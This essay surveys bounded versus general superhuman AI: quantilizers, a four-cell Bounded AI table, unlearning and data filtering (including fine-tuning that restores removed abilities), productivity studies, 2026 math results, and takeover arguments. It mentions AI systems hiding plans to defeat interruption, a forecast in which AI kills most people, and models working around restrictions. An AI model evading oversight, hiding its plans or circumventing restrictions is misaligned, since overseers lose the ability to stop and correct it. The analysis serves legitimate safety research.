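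$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This result is attractive because nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cap on harm achieves a higher expected score.

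If an action drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an action chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. That risk may be acceptable for one decision. Over 1,000 independent uses at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for the trusted distribution.

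### What the guarantee assumes

The trusted distribution has to be safe, and the designers have to be able to sample from it. If they learn it from real office records, it will include some fraud, and the quantilizer can make that fraud up to 1/q times more common.

The score's errors also have to run mostly in one direction, because the proof accounts for hidden harms but not hidden benefits. If ordinary actions often have large unseen harms and benefits, the two may cancel out for a person, while a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that if hidden consequences can be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee unless q is 1, which means copying the trusted distribution. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either copying the distribution or maximizing the score.

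The result also applies to only one decision at a time. Each of 1,000 small payments can look like one a careful person would make, even if together they empty the account. Designers can treat the whole series as a single action, but then they need a trusted distribution over entire series. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming the costs are independent.

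Perhaps the most important limitation is that the guarantee weakens as the system becomes more capable. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose a plan that a careful person would think of once in a billion tries unless q is around one in a billion. At that setting, the cap on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. *When to use quantilization* recommends the method only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough. A quantilizer based on human behavior is therefore a plausible design for a good assistant, but a poor route to general superhuman AI.

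Quantilizers have had mixed results in experiments. Carey tested them on three simple control problems and games with deliberately flawed scores. In all three, they beat a system that maximized the score. They did clearly better than plain imitation of human players in only one, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only case that met the conditions for the guarantee.

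Best-of-n sampling, already common with language models, is closely related to quantilization. A model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of getting any particular answer is at most n times the chance of drawing it once, so the best of 100 has the same cap on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how often extreme scores occur, that best-of-n avoids a severe form of over-optimization, whereas the usual alternative, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, does not.

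Staying close to the starting system helps only if that system is sound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the starting system's answers have a true value of 0.31. Optimizing a flawed score raises this to 0.67 at first, but optimizing harder lowers it to 0.40. With a different flawed score, even a tightly limited search lowers the true value to 0.04, because a bad answer with a high score was easy to reach from the start.

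### The Bounded AI proposal

In March 2025, Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a way to combine several of these limits. The proposal is for a pessimistic scenario in which nobody manages to pause AI development or learns in time how to align arbitrarily powerful systems. In that scenario, developers could still build systems that have large effects, as long as those effects stay inside a chosen domain and obey constraints there.

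Developers would describe each system in a four-cell table that states, for effects inside and outside its domain, how large the effects can be and how reliably people can interrupt them. A system counts as Bounded AI if the four entries are enough to infer that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. The less certain developers are about a bound, the stronger the means of interruption they need. The bounds should also be tighter outside the domain, where people usually have less control over what happens next.

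Here is how the table might look for an office assistant that handles a small company's email and pays its bills.

| | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain: the company's mailbox and its regular suppliers | It can pay only suppliers on a fixed list, using bank details it can't edit, up to $2,000 a day. It can archive emails but not delete them. | Every payment waits 24 hours before it leaves the bank. One button cancels all waiting payments and cuts off the assistant's access. |
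| Outside the domain: everyone and everything else | It can't email strangers, open accounts, install software or change its own permissions. | Nobody can recall an email once it has gone, so the manager approves each one that leaves the company. |

Under the limits in the top row, an assistant that made only wrong payments for a week before anyone noticed would issue at most $14,000. The last $2,000 would still be pending, so at most $12,000 would have been paid out, all of it to suppliers the company knows and could ask for a refund. This comes close to Aguirre's standard, provided that the bank, not the assistant, enforces the limits.

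The bottom right cell is the weak one. A manager who approves forty emails a day will start to skim them, and might miss one that tells a supplier the highest price the company will pay. The supplier is on the approved list, but the company can't control what it does with that information. For this kind of computer assistant, Mateusz would allow general computer skills but forbid the skill needed to get around the safety measures, and would add checks as the tasks become riskier.

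The proposal rests on Mateusz's conjecture that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of ability combinations that are enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. Systems in this zone would have uneven abilities, so each would be useful in only a few domains.

AlphaFold is the best evidence for the conjecture, since it has already sped up biology and can't take over anything. Mateusz also pointed to the unevenness of language models in early 2025, when a model could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. This evidence is weaker because nobody designed those gaps and, as Mateusz allowed, they might close. The post also cited the models' limited economic impact at the time, which is much weaker evidence now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

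In some domains, an AI may not be able to bring great benefits without also being able to do unacceptable damage. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities needed for one are hard to separate from those that could lead to the other, and his examples include medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems. The proposal rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand the field well enough to say what a safe effect would be, but it allows automating subtasks that people can check. One commenter on the post doubted that anyone yet knows how to build an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain without also reasoning well about everything else.

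Interruption works only if people notice that something is going wrong while they can still prevent unacceptable damage. Mateusz concedes that a system capable of hiding its plans could make interruption fail.

### Removing abilities in practice

To keep a model inside such a zone, developers have to prevent it from having certain abilities. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material, or train a finished model to suppress it, which is called unlearning. Researchers usually test these methods by measuring how much further training, or fine-tuning, it takes to bring the ability back.

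In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on the rest. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models about dangerous biology, using 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. In earlier work, such added safeguards, including unlearning, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. In this study, they weakened quickly even under training on ordinary encyclopedia text.

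Filtering individual tokens out of training data works better than filtering out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while leaving biology intact. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little biology. To recover medical ability, it needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had been trained on medicine and then put through unlearning, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

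The tenfold advantage of filtering is therefore not fixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) reported that a one-billion-parameter model with medical documents filtered out needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. Adding unlearning raised this to about 150,000. When they also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at medical text, it took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Even that is only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on. Much of the difference from the 300 million tokens in the biology study probably comes from what each study measured, since a model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer specialist questions.

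*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) comes closest to turning a general model into a narrow one. The method makes a model forget everything except one chosen field and the language skills needed to discuss it. But after the model was trained further on 400 ordinary examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 40 percent of the time. A model trained from scratch on the chosen field's data never learned to produce usable language, so, at least with this method, a narrow language model has to start out as a general one.

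Filtering also requires someone to find the harmful material, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labeling it accurately at scale as the critical difficulty. Developers can instead steer dangerous knowledge into one part of the network during training and then delete that part. The paper cites work in which this method succeeded even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, a level at which filtering fails.

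All these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. A skill such as persuasion would be much harder to filter out, because people persuade each other in nearly every kind of text. Losing it would also make an assistant less useful. Mateusz would forbid a laboratory assistant to model human psychology well, which is reasonable for a system that tests drugs. But an assistant without social knowledge couldn't help a daughter talk to her mother about moving into care. Many of the limits on a common-sense assistant therefore have to come from outside the model.

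### The model and the system around it

An AI can be bounded at the level of the model, by what the network itself can do, or at the level of the system, by the software, permissions and people around it. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a bound on the model can fail to bound the system. They gave their filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer, as a search tool might. The models did well even though they hadn't learned the subject, so a system that combined such a model with a search engine would have the ability that the filtering was meant to remove. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the model from using the passages in this way. None of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

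System bounds such as Replit's separate databases can work where model bounds fail, but each one protects only the system it belongs to. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a spending limit or approval step, and a company can remove them for a customer who finds them annoying. A model bound is part of the weights, so copies of the model keep it, although fine-tuning can weaken it.

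The two also depend on each other. As Mateusz points out, the effects of the whole system are what matter, and these can grow when developers add tools and shrink when they add monitoring. Monitoring and permissions work only if the model can't get around them. For example, a $2,000 limit is a real bound on an assistant that can't break into the bank's software, but a system that can break in could disobey the limit as it could any other instruction.

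When a company keeps a model on its own servers, the gap between model and system can even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive biology out of the model and store it in a separate database, available to the model only when it is serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers, while a stranger using the same model would get answers drawn from almost no knowledge of the subject.

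## How much of the benefit needs general superhuman AI

Limits make a system less useful, and how much that matters depends on what people would give up. Some advocates of bounded AI think they would give up very little. Their argument runs:

1. What people want from AI is a list of specific goods, such as cures, cheap energy, good advice and help with chores.
2. A specialized system or an assistant can supply each of them.
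3. So generality beyond the human level adds little.

Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. He thinks the world should give better tools to the nuclear physicists and medical researchers it already has. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argued much the same at a conference in November 2024. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* quotes him calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

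### Whether the goods fit on a list

Tegmark asked his audience who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many people raised a hand. Nobody did when he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it. He didn't ask about anything in between, such as getting cures ten years sooner at some risk of losing control of AI, which is closer to the choice people disagree about.

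A list also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet. Someone writing one in 1925 could have asked for a cure for pneumonia but not for the internet. Some people also want things that don't fit on a list. OpenAI's leaders want a faster economy, and a government may want better AI than its rival has, however good the rival's AI turns out to be.

Aguirre anticipates part of this. He argues that if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, humanity can wait until someone can build it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. That reply depends on how much harm the delay does, and in making it he concedes that the list might be incomplete. The first premise is therefore a fair account of what most people would ask for today, but it is less reliable as a guide to what they would be glad to have in fifty years.

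### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a good test of the second premise because it only predicts protein structures and biologists have had it since July 2021. Before that, finding a protein's structure took months or years of experiments and often cost $100,000 or more. Researchers had solved about 130,000 unique structures in five decades. AlphaFold's free database holds more than 200 million predictions.

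Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that the methods of 218,000 articles include elements of AlphaFold 2, which was released in 2021. Researchers who built on it submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate than other structural biologists, but published only about 2.5 percent more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab ran the study with support from Google DeepMind, AlphaFold's developer.

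Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the total number of new experimental structures across the field had hardly changed. Both findings can be true, because the scientists who took up AlphaFold might have produced more anyway, or they may have produced more while others produced less. The total matters more for judging how much biology gained.

AlphaFold's clearer effect was on which proteins biologists study. Before AlphaFold, only about 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. Scientists learned little from its predictions about those proteins but a great deal about the others, so Hill and Stein could compare the two groups. Research on the proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on those with one, and 35 to 40 percent in 2024.

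AlphaFold also made some experiments easier. In x-ray crystallography, researchers pass x-rays through a protein crystal and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they start with a rough model, which used to come from a similar protein whose structure was already known. By the end of Hill and Stein's data, more than half of the reported starting models for proteins with no such relative came from AlphaFold.

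Public data so far show no sign that any of this has reached medicine. Hill and Stein counted laboratory tests of whether possible drugs act on particular proteins and found no shift toward the newly predicted ones. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. One explanation they suggest is that scientists first need to learn what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals.

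AlphaFold has therefore supplied one step toward a cure. A defender of the second premise can argue that other specialized systems will supply the remaining steps, but the conditions for this are demanding. The Innovation Growth Lab describes AlphaFold as suited to problems that block progress across a whole field, have a great many possible solutions, and come with training data. Protein structure met the last condition because biologists had deposited their results in a public archive for decades. Nobody has a comparable record of what each protein does in a living person.

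A general superhuman system would face the same shortage of data. It might get further with less data by combining hints from thousands of papers in different fields, which a structure predictor can't do, but we can only guess how much further.

### Assistants at work

The evidence on assistants is more direct, because employers can give an assistant to some workers before others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer support workers while a large company introduced a tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. The tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

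With the tool, workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more. Workers with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. Some of the improvement lasted when outages stopped the tool's suggestions, so the workers had apparently learned something. The most skilled workers gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

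Alibaba's results were less impressive. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomized trial in early 2024 with 5,940 customer service workers, all in their first year. Workers with access to an assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, finished chats 1.1 percent faster and got ratings 1.2 percent higher. But their customers were just as likely as other workers' customers to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after more than a third of all chats.

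The average effects were small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that actually using the assistant had effects roughly four times as large, but they still found no effect on repeat contacts. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These workers, who handle several chats at once, spent longer away from each conversation when they used the assistant.

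These assistants helped even though they are old and weak by late-2026 standards. Much of the help seems to have come from passing on what experienced workers already knew, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. Passing on such knowledge is valuable wherever good practice exists but is unevenly spread, as in much of medicine, teaching and office work. We can infer little from this about goods that nobody yet knows how to produce.

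### Where the gains get stuck

If the third claim is right, making AI much more capable should give people only a little more of what they want. Software development offers some support, because developers have already used several generations of increasingly capable tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers as they took up three kinds of AI: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by about 40 percent. With all three, the increase was 180 percent. Developers wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

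New apps also became more common in marketplaces, but in the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so other causes can't be ruled out as firmly as in a randomized trial. Demirer and colleagues compared them with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

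Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25, which is very low. For a single stage with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the model gives

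$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where Y is the stage's output, A is the code that reaches it and H is the human effort available to review it. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent, because the reviewers can't keep up.

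The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to use them, and argues that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Electricity and the internet are "normal" in this sense because both took decades to transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the same of AI, and they considered superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

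Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization. They now stress how transformative AI could be, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They still hold that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. They also want institutions to reform and society's resilience to become central to managing AI's risks, with alignment as one defense among several.

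In the restatement, Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who point out a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. For example, a skeptic might answer the claim that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases by saying that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but think the skeptic should also ask how to speed them up, perhaps with computer simulations or different rules. Such reforms would help a bounded system about as much as a superhuman one, so they are worth having whichever kind of system we aim to build.

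Bottlenecks give the third claim only limited support. In the formula, doubling A alone raises output by 21 percent, but doubling both A and H doubles it. A system that could also review the code, decide which apps were worth making and explain them to customers would increase H. So when the bottleneck is human thinking, the argument favors more general AI. It favors bounded AI only when thinking can't speed up the slow step, such as waiting to see whether a patient stays well.

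### What general models did in 2026

Mathematics has hardly any bottlenecks of that kind, and general AI models have now done things there that no person had managed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that they certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

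A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of values, and computer scientists had used this to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's machine-checked proof and the simpler versions that researchers posted within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents another refutation and reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

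OpenAI also tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is progress on about 9 percent of the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after posting them because of a sign error.

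These results count against the claim that specialized systems are enough, because general models produced them. They also weaken the idea that we can list in advance the problems we want AI to solve. Computer scientists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years, and few would have thought to ask AI to refute it.

These results are less of a problem for bounded AI. None of these models is superhuman at nearly everything, and for most of OpenAI's results, a person supplied a problem and the model returned a paper. That makes the model a consultant on the autonomy scale that Morris and colleagues use, meaning that it does substantial work but only when a person asks for it. The model did not need to spend money, contact anyone or keep working after it had answered. The mathematics required broad training and great skill in one subject, and a developer could provide both while strictly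 limiting what the system may do.

### Specialized and general systems at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high school students, allows a closer comparison. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

In 2024 Google DeepMind unofficially entered two specialized systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days. The two unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

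In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested a general model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. DeepMind used a version of Gemini, and OpenAI used an experimental model. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limits. Each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

Google's general model and AlphaProof were tested a year apart on different problems, and the general model had extra training in mathematics, so their results don't show that generality was the advantage. The startup Harmonic also reported that Aristotle, a specialized system that writes proofs in Lean, had solved five of the 2025 problems. AlphaProof was not entirely specialized either, since Google DeepMind had used a Gemini model to translate a large collection of practice problems for it.

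The safest conclusion is that general models caught up with specialized ones in mathematics, a field that suits specialized systems unusually well. A laboratory that wants the best mathematical assistant now has good reason to start with a general model and then narrow it. The two kinds have also partly merged, since general models now write proofs in the formal language that AlphaProof used.

Tegmark's own plan for tool AI shows how much bounded AI may depend on general ability. People would specify what a tool should do, and a powerful AI that nobody needs to trust would write the tool and a proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could rely on the tool without understanding how it works. But the AI that writes it might have to be close to the AGI that Tegmark wants to prevent. Aguirre suggests combining many limited components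 into a system that is highly general and capable only as a whole. If that worked, the benefits would still come from something near general superhuman AI, though it would be built from controllable parts.

### Which goods are quick to check

A computer can check a proof in Lean without waiting for real-world results, which makes training easier and lets users rely on the answer. Most of what people want from AI takes longer to check, for reasons that vary from case to case.

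| Good | What bounded AI could supply | What general superhuman AI might add | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures | Protein structures, candidate drugs, help for researchers | A better understanding of disease, so that fewer trials fail | Trials in people |
| Cheap energy | Better materials, forecasts and control of power plants | New kinds of plant, perhaps new physics | Construction, permits, local consent |
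| Good advice | Broad knowledge, warnings, a comparison of the options | Insight beyond that of any one expert | The person's own decision, and seeing how it turns out |
| Help with chores | Enough common sense to run a household robot | Cheaper and more capable robots | Manufacturing and testing in homes |

General superhuman AI would probably add the most in finding cures. Trials would still take time, because a side effect that appears after five years takes five years to observe, and doctors would have to check a simulation against real trials before trusting it in place of one. But progress is slow partly because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If better choices of which drugs to test raised the success rate from 10 percent to 30 percent, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs, even if no trial ran faster.

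Those choices depend on understanding how a drug affects a whole person, which requires knowledge from many fields. Specialized systems could improve them, and a general system might improve them more. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Generality adds a great deal for someone whose disease researchers might cure in eight years with a general system but in twenty with specialized ones.

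In energy, a computer can check some steps quickly, such as whether a proposed material should be stable. Then somebody has to make the material, build a plant and connect it to the grid. Superhuman engineering could lead to a design that is faster to build, but it couldn't settle whether the people who live beside a new power line agree to it, since they may understand the plan and still object. If an AI system quickly persuaded them, that would raise the question of whether they had really consented.

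It is harder to judge how much good advice depends on superhuman skill. The superhuman planner's most valuable finding was that a change of medication had caused the mother's falls, but an assistant with ordinary medical knowledge could have suggested that possibility too. Much of the value of advice comes from raising the right consideration at the right time, which rarely takes superhuman skill.

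It is also unclear how soon any AI will give superhuman advice on open-ended questions. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Newer models may do better, but a developer training a model to give good advice about a career or a marriage would have to wait years to find out which advice was good.

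Chores need the least intelligence of the four, and anyone can see whether the dishes are clean. The difficulty is mostly physical. A robot that handles 100 dishes a day and drops one in a thousand would break about three a month, which most households wouldn't accept. Developers can reduce breakages with better sensors, better motors and practice in ordinary kitchens, without making the robot superhuman at unrelated tasks such as mathematics.

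## What could go wrong under each aim

A household robot that breaks three dishes a month does harm that its owner can see, pay for and stop. People who fear general superhuman AI expect harm that nobody could stop or repair. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out their argument in order to look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version, which comes down to four claims:

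1. The goals of a general superhuman AI will differ somewhat from ours.
2. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power.
4. People can't undo early mistakes.

If all four are true, an AI whose goals are slightly wrong could take control of the future, and people wouldn't get a second try.

### Goals that differ from ours

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers train a model on examples and ratings, and what it learns won't exactly match what people value. Most people accept this but disagree about how much a small mismatch matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that human values are fragile. For example, an AI that shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one perfect moment forever.

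Grace objects that this example removes a value completely, while training tends to produce small errors. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. People's values also differ, so an AI's values only have to fall within a fairly wide range. Grace can't describe a slight error in an AI's values that would be an absolute disaster.

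Grace also concedes the main reply, that training might produce a system that understands what its developers want and acts accordingly only until it is free to pursue something else, which could be almost anything. Another weakness of the comparison with faces is that a generated face only has to resemble those in the training photographs, whereas a superhuman system would act in situations that nobody has encountered before, where no example shows what people would want. An AI's goals would almost certainly differ somewhat from ours, but the argument depends on their differing in ways that would still matter when the AI is powerful, which is much less certain.

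### Resources and shutdown

Almost any project goes better with more money and computers, and stops if someone switches off the system working on it. Bostrom argued that AIs with very different final goals would therefore tend to seek resources and protect themselves, a pattern called instrumental convergence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a prominent critic of this idea. His November essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast. In that ending, an AI covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining people too great an obstacle, and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

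Pinker has long argued that such stories confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that happen to occur together in humans. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he said that an AI that made paperclips at the expense of everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power.

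But instrumental convergence doesn't require a will to power. The AI in the forecast takes land because its project needs it, as a builder does. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already explained the idea in a podcast debate with Pinker. An intelligent paperclip AI could know that people object and still not be motivated to stop. Pinker's prediction that nobody would give such a system power is more relevant, but it assumes that people could recognize one in time.

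Grace's objection is harder to answer. A system can push reliably toward a goal without always taking the action that best serves it. A system that did always take that action would have reason to control anything useful. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It gets the house tidy without ever searching for strange new ways to do so. Buyers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also argues that not all goals lead to power-seeking, and that systems with bounded goals could together provide a comprehensive range of services.

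On the other hand, people will pay for a system that works out its own strategy, because it saves them the trouble. Grace expects companies to build systems that are more goal-directed than would be best for society, because other people bear some of the harm. So the claim about resources and shutdown holds for an ideal maximizer, but it is uncertain how far it applies to the systems companies will build.

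### The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

A thought experiment usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky shows how an innocent goal could lead to disaster. In Davis's retelling of Bostrom's version, an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the resources of the earth and then the galaxy to build more computers. In a companion story, an AI turns the galaxy into paperclips. Even if it is told to make exactly one million, it makes them and then uses up the universe checking its count.

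In November 2026 an AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with guidance from a mathematician, without taking over anything. The thought experiment partly relies on the idea that such a hard problem could absorb any amount of computing power, but this proof needed only the computers already supplied by the company that ran the model. It shows that a system can solve a problem that had defeated every mathematician for more than 160 years, then return its answer and stop. This supports Grace and Drexler, who both doubt that great ability has to come with an unlimited drive to reach a goal.

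The case is weaker evidence about a general superhuman AI. Claude couldn't have taken over the world's computers, so we learn little from the fact that it didn't. It also wasn't a maximizer of the kind in the story, so the case doesn't show what one would do. And Anthropic's models have worked around restrictions to finish much more mundane tasks.

The task also had a clear end, because a computer could check the proof and people could decide that the check was good enough. In the thought experiment, the machine makes that decision, and it always finds a reason to check again. Many jobs people want to give an AI, such as keeping a company profitable, have no clear end.

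### Intelligence and power

Davis thinks Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and then assumes that power grows with it. Bostrom points out that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger one came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us what we are to mice, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

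Davis also argues that running a machine faster only saves time, because a machine that is ten times slower can do the same things for someone willing to wait ten times as long. This holds for proving a theorem but not for a contest. An attacker who needs one week to find a flaw in the bank's software can exploit it before a defender who needs ten weeks has found it.

In Pinker's version of the objection, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that we have no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets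 and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. He also notes that in 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

Alexander is probably right about where the models are heading, but he mainly shows that they improve at many tasks together. It doesn't follow that a better model can do much more in the world. Pinker's point about experiments still holds and can be made more precise.

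### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compares how much intelligence, knowledge and control each contribute to what an AI can do. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, published the model in November 2026. It scores all three from 0 to 1 and adds up an agent's impact as

$$IKC + KC + C$$

Here, I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge, and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and allowed to take. IKC is what the agent can discover and put to use, KC is what it can do by following known procedures, and C is what it can do through control alone. For example, a dictator of ordinary ability can do enormous harm because other people carry out the dictator's orders.

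The sum can be rewritten as C(1 + K + IK), so doubling control doubles the total, while raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases it by at most half. Luuk's conclusion that governments should worry more about control than about intelligence therefore follows partly from the form of the equation. Luuk presents the sum as a way to keep track of the different routes to impact, not as a measured law.

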